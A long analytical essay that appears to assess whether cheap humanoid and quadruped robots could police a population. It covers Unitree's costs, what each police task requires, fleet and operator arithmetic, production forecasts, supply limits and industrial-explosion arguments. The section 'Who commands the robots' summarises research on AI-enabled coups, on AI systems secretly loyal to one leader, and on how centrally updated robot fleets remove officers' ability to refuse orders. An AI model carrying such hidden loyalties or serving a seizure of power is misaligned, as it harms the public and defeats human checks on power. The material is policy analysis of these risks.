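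A quadruped costs Unitree an average of 13,100 yuan. Even if the twelve joints made up that entire cost, each would cost less than 1,100 yuan, about half of what Katz spent on the parts for an actuator in 2018. A robot also needs a battery, a computer and a body, so each joint probably costs closer to 500 or 600 yuan. The average includes large industrial robots, so the joints in a Go2 may cost even less.

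Unitree buys a lot from other companies, even though it has in-house production. Direct materials alone were 73 to 82 percent of its costs, so claims that bought-in parts make up only 14 to 18 percent can't refer to everything it buys. They could be true of a narrower category, such as finished modules that Unitree installs unchanged. About half of its purchases in 2025 were mechanical parts, mostly items such as machined metal, castings and plastic pieces. Unitree assembles many of these into its own joints.

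Cheng's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* describes a mixed system in which Unitree makes some core components and assembles the robots, while contractors do standard jobs such as injection moulding. According to the prospectus, contractors even wind some of the wire for its motors. Contract work came to only 3.5 percent of Unitree's operating costs in 2025, but that figure excludes the finished parts it bought.

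Unitree also saves money by using the same parts in several products. Cheng reports that it reuses joint drives, mechanical structures, battery management and software across its humanoids and quadrupeds. Humanoid sales can then help recover the cost of developing a joint for a robot dog, and larger orders for the same gears may lower their price. These savings depend on both design and scale, so attributing them entirely to either one would be misleading.

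Comparing Unitree with its competitors gives some idea of how much size alone matters. UBTECH had higher revenue than Unitree in 2025 (2.0 billion yuan against 1.7 billion) but a lower gross margin (38 percent against 60). Deep Robotics, a quadruped maker also based in Hangzhou, had revenue of 337 million yuan and a margin of 53 percent. That margin is close to the 57 percent Unitree earned on quadrupeds, though Deep Robotics had less than half of Unitree's quadruped revenue.

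These comparisons weaken the case that size alone produces high margins, though they don't rule out scale as a cause of low unit costs. UBTECH sells many other products, including teaching robots and lawnmowers, and a company can earn a high margin by charging more. An industry source quoted by Cheng made a more direct comparison, saying that Unitree builds a quadruped for less than some rivals charge for a similar one. The source did not give figures.

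Unitree doesn't mention a new material when it explains why its costs fell, and none of the twelve core technologies in its prospectus is a newly discovered substance. Steel, aluminium, copper and other basic materials made up less than 1 percent of its purchases in 2025, so lower prices for the raw materials it buys directly could have saved it very little. That figure understates how much metal Unitree uses, because suppliers turn most of the metal into parts before Unitree buys it.

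Unitree says it uses composites extensively in its robot bodies, with the outer shell also serving as the frame. Composites would count as new materials under the definition used here if earlier models did not contain them. But Unitree credits them with making a compact body strong and stiff enough, and does not claim that they lowered the cost. Of its technologies, Unitree most clearly describes its lidar as cheaper, and it attributes this to the way the device scans, rotates and guides light.

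Supporters of the materials view could fairly answer that these accounts would not reveal an improvement in battery cells or magnets, because Unitree would record it as a cheaper battery or motor part, in the same category as savings from bulk buying. Batteries belong to a group of electrical items that made up 22 percent of purchases in both 2023 and 2025. The steady share gives no sign that batteries became cheaper faster than other parts, but the group also includes wiring and lights, which could hide a change in battery prices.

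### Sales and profit in 2026

Unitree's growth slowed in 2026. First-quarter revenue was 423 million yuan, 68 percent more than a year earlier, but adjusted profit fell 53 percent to 40 million yuan, according to 陈 (2026). The company blamed the lower profit on fast-growing operating expenses, which are separate from unit cost. For the first half, it expected revenue to grow 36 to 45 percent and adjusted profit to fall 6 to 22 percent.

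These figures don't show whether robots became cheaper to make in 2026. Unitree warned investors that weaker demand for rented robots could lead manufacturers to compete on price, and that it might have to cut its own prices.

The R1's price is the hardest to explain from the published accounts. At 29,900 yuan in June 2026, it was less than half of what Unitree's average humanoid cost to build in 2025. To earn the 63 percent gross margin its humanoids earned that year, Unitree would have to build an R1 for about 11,000 yuan. That is less than its average quadruped cost, even though the R1 has 20 to 26 joints and a quadruped has twelve. Unitree may have found a much cheaper way to build small humanoids, but the R1 more likely earns a thinner margin than the robots the company sold in 2025.

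## Whether robots built from today's parts could police a population

Cheap robots make coercion cheaper only if they can do some of what police officers do. Unitree's R1 humanoid, which starts at 29,900 yuan, runs for about an hour on a charge and can hold about 2 kilograms with one arm, according to the company. Unitree's start-up procedure requires a person to hold the robot by a handle behind its shoulders while it gets ready to stand.

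### The cheapest robots and the most capable ones

Much stronger humanoids exist. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2025) describes one that the company designed for factories.

| | Unitree R1 | Boston Dynamics Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 123 cm | 190 cm |
| Weight | 27 to 29 kg | 90 kg |
| Running time | about 1 hour | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting |
| Load | about 2 kg per arm | 30 kg sustained, 50 kg briefly |
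| Hands | optional on the top version | fingers and palms that sense touch |
| Weather | no rating listed | dustproof, survives brief immersion, −20 to 40°C |

A police force couldn't simply order an Atlas robot in 2026. Boston Dynamics publishes no price for it, and Interesting Engineering reports that Hyundai and Google DeepMind have reserved all of that year's output.

Roland Berger expects an advanced humanoid to sell for $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035, about three times as much as an entry-level one at $8,000 to $10,000. The advanced robot weighs 65 to 80 kilograms, about twice as much as the entry-level one, and its hands cost $1,400 instead of $333. The R1 already sells for about half of the entry-level price, so Roland Berger may have overestimated the price of cheap robots, or its entry-level robot may be better than the R1. In either case, a forecast that combines the R1's price with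 Atlas's abilities describes a robot that nobody sells.

### What each police task requires

Policing a population involves watching people, blocking their way, dispersing crowds, searching people and buildings, and detaining suspects. Watching is the easiest of these tasks for a robot because it requires no contact. A fixed camera can often do it for less money, but a robot can move to a better position and speak to people.

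Weather is a bigger problem. Strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the cameras and radar on Chinese traffic robots, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). The robot company AiMOGA hopes to sell police robots in the Middle East because the heat there is hard on human officers, but Atlas's limit of 40°C would rule out many summer afternoons in the Gulf.

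Blocking takes weight and balance. A standing robot that doesn't step backwards will fall over when:

push × height of the push > weight × distance from its centre of mass to the edge of its feet

The R1 weighs about 265 newtons. If its feet extend 10 centimetres behind its centre of mass (a guess), a push of about 27 newtons at a height of 1 metre would tip it over, roughly the force needed to hold up a 2.7-kilogram bag. If Atlas's feet extend 15 centimetres behind its centre of mass, tipping it with a push at 1.4 metres would take about 95 newtons, which most adults could manage easily. Both robots could resist harder pushes by stepping or leaning, but a robot in a tight cordon has little room to step. Police who only wanted to close a street could block it with parked vans instead.

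Dispersing a crowd depends partly on what people think will happen if they stay. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists a maximum recommended load of about 20 kilograms for the company's four-legged robot, enough for a loudspeaker, lights and some of the equipment police already use on crowds. Judgement is the harder problem because, in smoke and noise, the robot would have to tell an attacker from someone who has fallen or can't get out, and a mistake could kill.

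A robot can search a building more easily than it can search a person. The optional arm on Boston Dynamics' Spot robot lifts up to 11 kilograms and has a camera in its gripper, according to the company's *Arm and gripper specifications*, so it can move light objects and look behind them. Searching someone's clothing requires a good sense of touch. Roland Berger says a robot hand needs more than 100 sensors to match human touch, and that advanced hands last less than a year in heavy use.

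Detaining an adult who resists is the policing task furthest from what current robots can do. Spot's arm can drag 25 kilograms across a carpet, a third of a 75-kilogram man's weight. Three Atlases could in principle carry him if he went limp, since each can hold 30 kilograms. If he struggled, the load on each robot would keep changing, and the robots would have to grip him firmly without breaking his arm. These limits matter less to a government willing to injure people, because an armed robot could threaten someone into staying put instead of holding them.

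### What police and armed forces have tried

In May 2026 the technology company SUPCON Information began putting robots on traffic duty in Hangzhou, and by August it had 15 there. They are 1.88 metres tall, weigh 98 kilograms, move on wheels and have no power to arrest anyone. AsiaOne reports that they work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control, moving between preset positions at junctions and warning people who ride without helmets or cross on red. Police teams monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. SUPCON says nearly 50 of the robots are working in about eight cities and expects close to 200 by the end of the year.

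SUPCON claimed in August that the Hangzhou robots had given more than 170,000 warnings and helped cut some common violations by over 40 percent. Reuters could not verify this. According to police figures in LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026), the robots had given more than 230,000 warnings by September and had reduced pressure on officers at major junctions by 30 to 50 percent during rush hour.

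The August total is roughly 100 warnings a day per robot. SUPCON also says its robots recognise violations with more than 95 percent accuracy. If one warning in twenty were wrong, about 8,500 people would have received a reminder they didn't deserve. That does little harm, but the same error rate in arrests would put thousands of innocent people in custody.

Other Chinese trials involve walking robots. NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026) describes a robot police station in the Bantian area with humanoids, robot dogs, drones and patrol vehicles. One of the humanoids, 1.38 metres tall and about 40 kilograms, patrols shopping areas alongside officers. Global Times' *Shanghai launches first human-robot collaborative urban management enforcement pilot program* (2026) describes a pilot in which a drone spotted a street merchant breaking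 the rules, officers decided what to do, and a humanoid explained the law. A local official said his bureau would focus on the robots' performance rather than on deploying more of them.

Singapore plans to have humanoid robots doing dangerous and routine tasks alongside its police and other public-safety officers by 2028 (Sun, 2026, *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*). In the United States, the news organisation Proof News counted at least 21 deployments of security robot systems in a decade (NPR, 2026, *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops*), which is very few for such a large country.

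Less is publicly known about armed forces. NDTV Profit cites a Reuters report that the Chinese military is exploring humanoids for patrols, logistics, urban operations and high-risk missions, but gives no purchase figures.

Some researchers expect robots to use force soon. "It's coming," said Ivan Sun, a professor at the University of Delaware, according to The News International's *AI-powered police robots to fight crime by 2028*. He told a scientific conference that robots could survive being shot or stabbed and could chase suspects without tiring. But he expects them to assist officers rather than replace them, and the Chinese authorities describe their trials the same way.

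### How many robots a post needs

A robot that guards a post around the clock needs a replacement while it charges. If it runs for R hours and charges for C hours, it is on duty for R hours out of every R + C, so:

robots per post = 1 + C / R

If a robot runs for two hours and then charges for two, each post needs two robots. A battery that held twice as much energy would let the robot run for four hours. If charging still took two hours, every two posts would need three robots. If charging took four hours, each post would still need two.

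Stored energy doesn't affect the result because it cancels out. Running time is the battery's energy divided by the power the robot uses, and charging time is the same energy divided by the power of the charger. The formula therefore becomes:

robots per post = 1 + power used / charging power

A bigger battery lets a government buy fewer robots only if the battery also charges at a higher power. But Roland Berger warns that charging in 30 to 60 minutes shortens a battery's life.

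Swapping batteries avoids most of the wait to recharge. An Atlas runs for up to four hours, and its battery takes an hour and a half to charge, so keeping 100 posts filled would take 138 robots if each had to wait for its own battery. But Atlas can change its own battery in three minutes, so the same posts would need only 102 robots and about 138 batteries, plus a few to cover breakdowns.

The R1 also has a quick-release battery, but a person would presumably have to change it. If each robot needed a new battery every hour and each change took three minutes, 100 robots would keep five people continuously busy. Each change would take longer if the person also had to hold the robot up while it restarted.

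Extra robots can't make up for a short running time if the charger is too far away. A robot that runs for R hours, charges for C hours and walks t hours each way spends only R − 2t hours at its post, so each post needs (R + C) / (R − 2t) robots. With two hours of running, two of charging and a 15-minute walk, that is about 2.7 robots. If the walk takes an hour, the robot has to turn back as soon as it arrives, and no number of robots is enough. Extra robots don't help in a long chase either, unless one happens to be waiting along the route.

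In an emergency such as a riot, a fleet of 200 robots that takes turns at 100 posts could send all 200, but on average each would be half charged, with an hour of running time left. Adding robots also can't make each one stronger or lighter. A battery that stores more energy per kilogram, such as a solid-state one, would help with these limits in a way that more robots can't.

Running times may improve without a new kind of battery. Roland Berger puts them at 2 to 8 hours today and reports an industry target of 16 hours by 2028, though designers have to reach it without adding weight.

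### Software and supervision

Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, said at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025 that robot hardware was already good enough and that the main obstacle was the AI models that control it. If he is right, cheaper motors and batteries would do little to bring robotic policing closer.

Unitree's plans for the money from its share sale fit this view. It intended to spend nearly half of the money, about 2.0 billion yuan, on AI models. The rest would go to developing robot bodies (about 1.1 billion), a factory (620 million) and new products (440 million).

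Roland Berger also thinks software is behind, by three to five years. It says robots are approaching human ability in controlled environments but need another five to ten years for open-ended ones, such as a city street. One reason is a shortage of training data. Developers of language models could use the huge amount of text people had already written, but there is no comparable stock of recordings of robots handling objects. Recordings of robots restraining people must be even rarer.

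Factory work gives some idea of how narrow the robots' abilities are. Interesting Engineering reports that a humanoid from the American company Figure AI moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in eleven months at a BMW factory. This was one of the best-documented humanoid deployments, and the robot repeated the same task in the same place. It logged about 1,250 hours, supposedly in daily ten-hour shifts, but that is only about 125 shifts, or roughly half the weekdays in the period.

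Still, Wang sells hardware, so he has a reason to call it good enough. Roland Berger, by contrast, says that critical parts such as actuators still have to become 50 to 90 percent cheaper. Better software also wouldn't let Atlas hold more than 30 kilograms. Unitree's budget is weak evidence of which problem is harder, because training AI models requires expensive computers.

Until the software improves, people will have to supervise the robots and take over when they get stuck. Suppose one operator supervises ten robots, and each needs help 5 percent of the time, at random. The chance that at least two need help at once is:

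1 − 0.95^10 − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 ≈ 9 percent

With twenty robots it rises to 26 percent. A short wait hardly matters for traffic reminders. In a riot, though, most of the robots would need help at once, so a government that had hired enough operators for an ordinary day would have far too few.

### What a robot costs compared with an officer

Suppose a police force needs two robots for each post. Each robot costs 100,000 yuan, in line with EngineAI's claim about practical humanoids, and lasts two years, as Knuhtsen and colleagues assumed for the G1. If annual repairs cost a fifth of the purchase price and electricity costs 3,000 yuan a year per post, the robots would cost 143,000 yuan a year for each post.

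A year has 8,760 hours. If an officer works 2,000 of them and costs 150,000 yuan a year, including pension and equipment, staffing one post around the clock takes 4.38 officers and costs 657,000 yuan a year. The table is based on the assumption that robot operators cost the same as officers. It also includes a robot at three times the price, to match the price gap Roland Berger gives between advanced and entry-level models.

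| Posts per operator | Yearly cost per post, 100,000-yuan robots | Yearly cost per post, 300,000-yuan robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 yuan | 1,080,000 yuan |
| 2 | 472,000 yuan | 752,000 yuan |
| 10 | 209,000 yuan | 489,000 yuan |
| 50 | 156,000 yuan | 436,000 yuan |

If each robot on duty needs its own operator, even free robots would save no money, because the operators cost as much as the officers they replace. The cheaper robot starts to save money when one operator can supervise about 1.3 posts, and the more expensive one at about 2.8 posts.

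Robot prices matter more once supervision is cheap. Halving the price of the 100,000-yuan robot would cut the total cost by only 9 percent with one operator per post, but by a third with one operator for every ten posts. People who say software is the limit and those who say price is the limit could therefore both be right, at different times.

Roland Berger's projection that humanoids will cost about $2 (roughly 14 yuan) an hour to run also depends on how many robots each operator supervises. On these assumptions, an operator costs 75 yuan an hour, so even if the robots were free, each operator would have to supervise at least five or six of them to meet the projection.

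These figures are too favorable to robots in one respect, because they treat a robot at a post as equal to an officer. If a post needed two robots on duty to do one officer's work, and each needed the same supervision, the cost at ten robots per operator would double to about 417,000 yuan. Robots would still be cheaper than officers for watching a street. The costs can't yet be compared for detaining people, because no number of R1s could do that reliably.

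### Who commands the robots

A ruler might want robots even if they cost more than officers, because officers can refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that anyone who wanted to seize power in the past needed many other people to cooperate, and that AI that can do their jobs could remove this check. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties that their builders have hidden, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable systems. On this view, who controls a robot fleet matters more than how much it costs.

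Robot fleets are easy to control from one place. Unitree updates the R1's software over the internet, and Boston Dynamics says that once one Atlas learns a skill, its owner can copy that skill to the whole fleet. A ruler with access to such a system could change how every robot behaves without having to persuade any officers. But the same access would let a hacker, a foreign manufacturer or a rebellious engineer turn the robots off.

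The number of operators also affects how many people a ruler has to trust. Staffing 100,000 posts around the clock with one operator each would take 438,000 people, any of whom could refuse. If each operator could supervise 50 posts, fewer than 9,000 operators would be enough, and the ruler could choose them for their loyalty. Better control software would therefore save money and weaken the check that Davidson and colleagues describe.

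A ruler with some loyal officers may need far fewer and less capable robots. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene. The loyal officers could search and detain people while robots watched streets and guarded buildings.

If robots took over 30 to 50 percent of officers' work, a generous reading of the Hangzhou police figures, 20,000 officers could do the work of about 29,000 to 40,000 without robots. The robots would only have to watch and warn people, as the traffic robots already do. They would add less in a country where cameras and drones already do most of the watching.

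The loyal officers would also have to be where the protests were. If protests broke out in fifty cities at once, 20,000 officers would average 400 per city, and the robots working with them couldn't make arrests.

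## Whether production growth or discovery would set the date

A government that wants to police people with robots needs enough robots, software that can run them, parts it can reliably buy, and possibly a battery or material that nobody has invented yet. It has to wait for whichever comes last:

date = latest of (enough robots, good enough software, secure supply, any discovery the task needs)

The date depends on whichever requirement is met last, so speeding up any other makes no difference. If factories could build the fleet by the end of 2029 but the software wouldn't be ready until 2033, finishing the fleet a year sooner would leave the date at 2033.

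### Forecasts and shipments in 2026

Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting Chinese companies to ship 14,000 humanoids that year. It later doubled the forecast to 28,000, then raised it to 50,000 in June, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*. The bank expects 446,000 a year by 2030.

ECNS attributes a much higher forecast for 2026, of 100,000 to 200,000 robots, to the data firm GGII, probably by mistake. *2026人形机器人产业展望* (任, 郑 and 周, 2026) reported in January that GGII expected Chinese shipments of 62,500, and that the higher range came from Xiong Rong, chief scientist at a humanoid innovation centre in Zhejiang province. Xiong was forecasting production, whereas Morgan Stanley counts only sales to outside customers and leaves out prototypes, robots on trial before an order and robots that makers keep for their own use.

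Shipments so far fit the lower forecasts better. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put worldwide shipments of humanoid robots in the first half of the year at just over 22,000. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that the firm counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the total to more than 38,000. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year would end at about 54,000. Reaching 62,500 would take 24,500 robots in the last quarter, and reaching 100,000 would take 62,000, nearly four times as many as in the third.

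Makers' own targets look even less reliable. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, but Counterpoint's figures imply that the company had shipped about 14,300 humanoids by the end of September.

An industry committee claimed a far higher count, with China alone shipping more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's figures for individual companies. AgiBot shipped 9,700 and Unitree just over 7,000, so other Chinese firms would have had to ship more than 23,000 between them, but Galbot, in third place, shipped about 1,100. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, put the world total at 19,100, close to Counterpoint's, according to WAM's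 *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

Even the lower counts show very fast growth. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments worldwide in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. In April, TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) had forecast that China's output would at most double.

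### How long a fleet of two million would take

Chinese state media usually put the country's police strength at about two million officers, so a fleet of two million robots would roughly match it. China's factories already run about that many industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics release *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). A government might need fewer, since two million robots would cover a million posts around the clock at two per post, as in the earlier cost example.

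If makers build 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and multiply their output by *r* each year, the total built after *n* years is:

total = 50,000 × (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1)

The last column of the table uses the growth of about 73 percent a year that Morgan Stanley's forecasts for 2026 and 2030 imply.

| Total built by the end of | Output triples yearly | Output doubles yearly | Morgan Stanley's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
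| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2027 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 136,000 |
| 2028 | 650,000 | 350,000 | 286,000 |
| 2029 | 2,000,000 | 750,000 | 544,000 |
| 2030 | 6,050,000 | 1,550,000 | 990,000 |
| 2031 | 18,200,000 | 3,150,000 | 1,760,000 |

Yearly tripling reaches two million at the end of 2029, yearly doubling in the spring of 2031, and Morgan Stanley's pace in early 2032.

Robots also wear out. If each lasts two years, the number still working reaches two million a few weeks into 2030 with tripling and in the autumn of 2031 with doubling. Wear causes only a short delay because, in an industry growing this fast, most of the robots ever built are nearly new.

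A larger problem is that most of the robots in these counts could not do police work. Counterpoint found that more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and training-data collection, while 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of theme parks by the end of the year. Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70 percent of shipments as industrial or commercial, but its commercial category may include robots that greet customers or perform in shopping centres.

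Many of the robots are also small. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (杨, 2026) names Unitree's G1 and AgiBot's Lingxi series as the leaders in small humanoids, which performers and researchers want. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, more than any other company, according to *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission, 2026).

If only one robot in ten is suitable for police work, makers have to build ten times as many to equip the same force. The extra wait is the time output takes to grow tenfold:

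delay = ln 10 / ln r

The delay is about 2.1 years with annual tripling and 3.3 years with annual doubling, which moves the dates to early 2032 and mid-2034. The delay is the same if every robot is suitable but the police get only a tenth of them.

Robot dogs could arrive sooner. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimate that makers built 81,000 quadrupeds in 2025 and that output was doubling every 10 months. At that rate, makers would build two million more by early 2029. The starting figure may be too high. They give Unitree about 40 percent of the market, but the 23,037 quadrupeds in its accounts would be only 28 percent of 81,000. If Unitree's share was 40 percent, the total was about 58,000, which would delay the fleet of two million by about four months. These robots could watch streets, but they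 would be little use for detaining people.

### Gears, screws and factories

If robot production tripled every year, precision gearboxes would soon run short. Denain and Rivière compared the world's yearly production of each robot part with the number in a typical humanoid. They counted about 3 million precision planetary gearboxes a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids a year at six per robot. Production of a second type, the cycloidal reducer, sets the same limit. Both calculations assume that humanoid makers buy the entire supply, although makers of factory robots need these gearboxes too.

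| | World supply would equip |
|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 humanoids a year |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

On the tripling path, makers would build 450,000 humanoids in 2028, just under the gearbox limit, and 1.35 million in 2029, nearly three times the limit. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on present plans. If it grew steadily in between, it would equip about 1.4 million robots in 2029, barely enough even if robot makers could buy every gearbox. The doubling path would need gearboxes for only 800,000 robots in 2030, when there would be enough for 2 million.

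Switching to low-ratio joints could ease the shortage, since robots with such joints can do without high-precision reducers. But hands with many actuators could make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus design has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and Denain and Rivière warn that such hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot. A police robot that only watches and warns people doesn't need hands like that, but one that searches people might.

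Roller screws are less of a constraint in principle, though the grinding machines that make them are also scarce. Late in 2026, Morgan Stanley still listed precision machining, equipment, skilled labour and production yields among manufacturers' difficulties, according to Mint's *Chinas humanoid robot investment set to accelerate*. Manufacturers can overcome all of these with money and time, without needing a new material.

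Denain and Rivière found that a Chinese company usually needs 10 to 12 months to build a factory and can do it in 6 to 9, while a Western company needs two years or more. They estimate that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot of floor. At that rate, making 1.35 million a year would take 15 million square feet, or about three plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

The density is optimistic, however. It is based on 60 percent of the output planned for a United States factory that the robot maker Agility designed to build 10,000 humanoids a year. The factory has been making 150 to 500 a year. At the upper rate, 1.35 million robots would need about 190 million square feet.

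Past emergencies show that output can triple every year for several years. After the United States mobilised for the Second World War, its fighter production grew 2.8-fold per year and its tank production 4.5-fold. But governments could order car factories to make tanks, and engineers already knew how to build a working tank. Synthetic rubber may be a better comparison for a new industry. Even with wartime money, the United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

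### Magnets and export controls

Magnet supply is more a political constraint than a physical one. If each robot contained 2 kilograms of neodymium magnets, as in the earlier example, two million robots would need 4,000 tonnes. The world makes at least 200,000 tonnes a year, so the fleet would take about 2 percent of one year's output.

China makes about nine-tenths of these magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium used in motor magnets, and for magnets that contain them. China announced broader controls that October, then suspended them for a year as part of a truce with the United States, but the April licence requirement stayed in force.

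Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in April 2025 that the licences had held up work on its humanoid robot, Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used in weapons. A foreign police force that planned to use robots against crowds might find it hard to give such an assurance. The Chinese police would not have this problem, so the licences could delay another country for years without delaying China.

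Chinese humanoid companies still rely on the American firm Nvidia for the computing hardware and software that train and run their robots, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. American export controls could therefore slow the buildup of a Chinese robot fleet even if China made every motor itself. To end this dependence, Chinese firms would need their own chips and software, and developing those is mostly a problem of engineering and manufacturing.

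### Whether anyone would buy the robots

Factories won't keep tripling their output if the robots don't sell. Morgan Stanley expects only small-scale commercial use in 2027, in selected tasks, and says repeat orders will be one of the main signs of progress. Counterpoint finds that factories and warehouses are still mostly testing humanoids. CnTechPost reported that Morgan Stanley also warned investors, after a research trip to Shenzhen, about too much competition in the near term and too much capacity in the long run.

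Forecasts for 2030 are similar. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million shipments worldwide that year, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000. The research firm Omdia thinks yearly shipments could pass one million by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). The agreement offers limited reassurance, because Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2026 more than tripled within six months.

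A government can solve the demand problem by ordering the robots itself. On the doubling path, a state that wanted two million robots by the end of 2031 would be buying nearly two-thirds of all the humanoids made from 2026 on. But it would have to commit the money before anyone had shown that the robots could do the job.

### The industrial-explosion argument

Some researchers think all of these forecasts are far too slow. They argue that once AI can do most human work, robots will build more robots and the factories to make them, so physical production will grow much faster than it ever has. They call this an industrial explosion.

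*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the price of a robot. It assumes that a good humanoid costs about $100,000 and can do a worker's job, and estimates a return of 200 percent a year. Such a robot pays for itself in less than six months. If its owner keeps spending the earnings on more robots, the number of robots doubles in:

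ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.35 years, or about four months

The paper treats self-financed growth as a soft lower limit, because outsiders would rush to invest in anything so profitable. Growth would then depend on how fast factories could build robots.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses better data and gets a slower growth rate. His data come from American government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what machines and buildings each one owns. An economy today can't grow much by building extra factories, because it has no workers to staff them. If robots did all the work, it could put nearly all of its output into more factories, power plants and robots. Binder calculates that production would then double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

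His calculation assumes the production methods of 2017 and no new technology. He finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth. If he is right, factories could expand a robot fleet enormously without any discovery in materials.

Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, because the machines that make robots are scarce today, while robot output rises to tens of millions a year. He also accepts that current AI is "not close to AGI", meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. His argument is about what would follow AGI, and he says nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

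The assumption about how much a robot earns is the weakest part of both calculations. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour and pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Figure AI's humanoid at BMW worked about 1,250 hours in eleven months. At that rate, the $30,000 robot would take almost nine months to pay for itself, even if it worked as fast as a person and never needed repairs.

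Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars, thinks reliability is the main obstacle. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), he recalls writing that small delivery robots were about to be everywhere. Six years later they still weren't, although the hardware had worked well from the start. He suspects that the cost of repairs and human help kept profits low. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype humanoid with all of a person's abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, durable robots.

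A police fleet of two million robots is a much smaller goal than 100 million, and if output doubled every year, it would arrive between five and six years earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, also answers that poor control holds humanoids back more than poor bodies do, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. Factories are already making thousands of bodies, so better AI could quickly make many of them useful. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once production is growing, but says nobody can predict how long it will take to make a robot reliable.

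*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes a different objection with a growth model. Its title refers to the observation that physical skills people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are harder to automate than reasoning. In its illustrative case, cognitive work becomes automatable after about 12 years and physical work after 92. The second figure depends on an assumption that automating physical work takes 100 million times as much computing power as is available at the start, while computing power grows at 20 percent a year:

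ln(100,000,000) / 0.2 ≈ 92 years

If computing power doubled every year instead, the wait would be 27 years. The paper gives a good reason to expect a gap between AI that can reason and robots that can work, but little reason to believe any particular length for it.

Other critics question what the growth calculations can tell us. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about his method. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer account, suggested that advanced chips might be the hardest thing to double every year, though he thought this unlikely to prevent fast growth. In the opposite direction, a reader of *The Industrial Explosion* asked why the speed at which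 animals reproduce should be an upper limit for machines.

Binder warns that rulers who no longer need citizens as taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to answer to them. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in an industrial explosion. They divide the explosion into three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines build more machines, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. Only the last phase clearly needs a scientific breakthrough, so a state could have police robots well before then.

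### From the laboratory to the factory

Discoveries usually take longer to reach the market than the robot fleet would take to build. Sagawa's 1982 neodymium magnet reached mass production unusually fast, in about three years. Manufacturers already made samarium-cobalt magnets by pressing and heating metal powder, and they could adapt that process.

The first lithium-ion cells went on sale in 1991, 11 years after John Goodenough's group at Oxford reported the lithium cobalt oxide cathode in 1980. Engineers still needed an anode that would survive repeated charging and a safe way to combine it with the cathode.

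Solid-state batteries have taken longer still. In 2011 a Japanese group led by Ryoji Kanno reported a solid that conducted lithium about as well as the liquid in ordinary cells. Toyota, which worked with the group, has said it aims to sell its first cars with solid-state batteries in 2027 or 2028, at least 16 years after that report.

If a laboratory found an excellent new material at the end of 2026 and it reached production as quickly as the magnet did, factories would be making it in quantity by the end of 2029, when the tripling path reaches two million robots. If it took as long as lithium-ion, that would not happen until 2037, years after the fleet was complete on all three paths. A material that improves the robots built before 2032 is therefore probably in a laboratory or pilot plant already.

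### Whether AI shortens the wait

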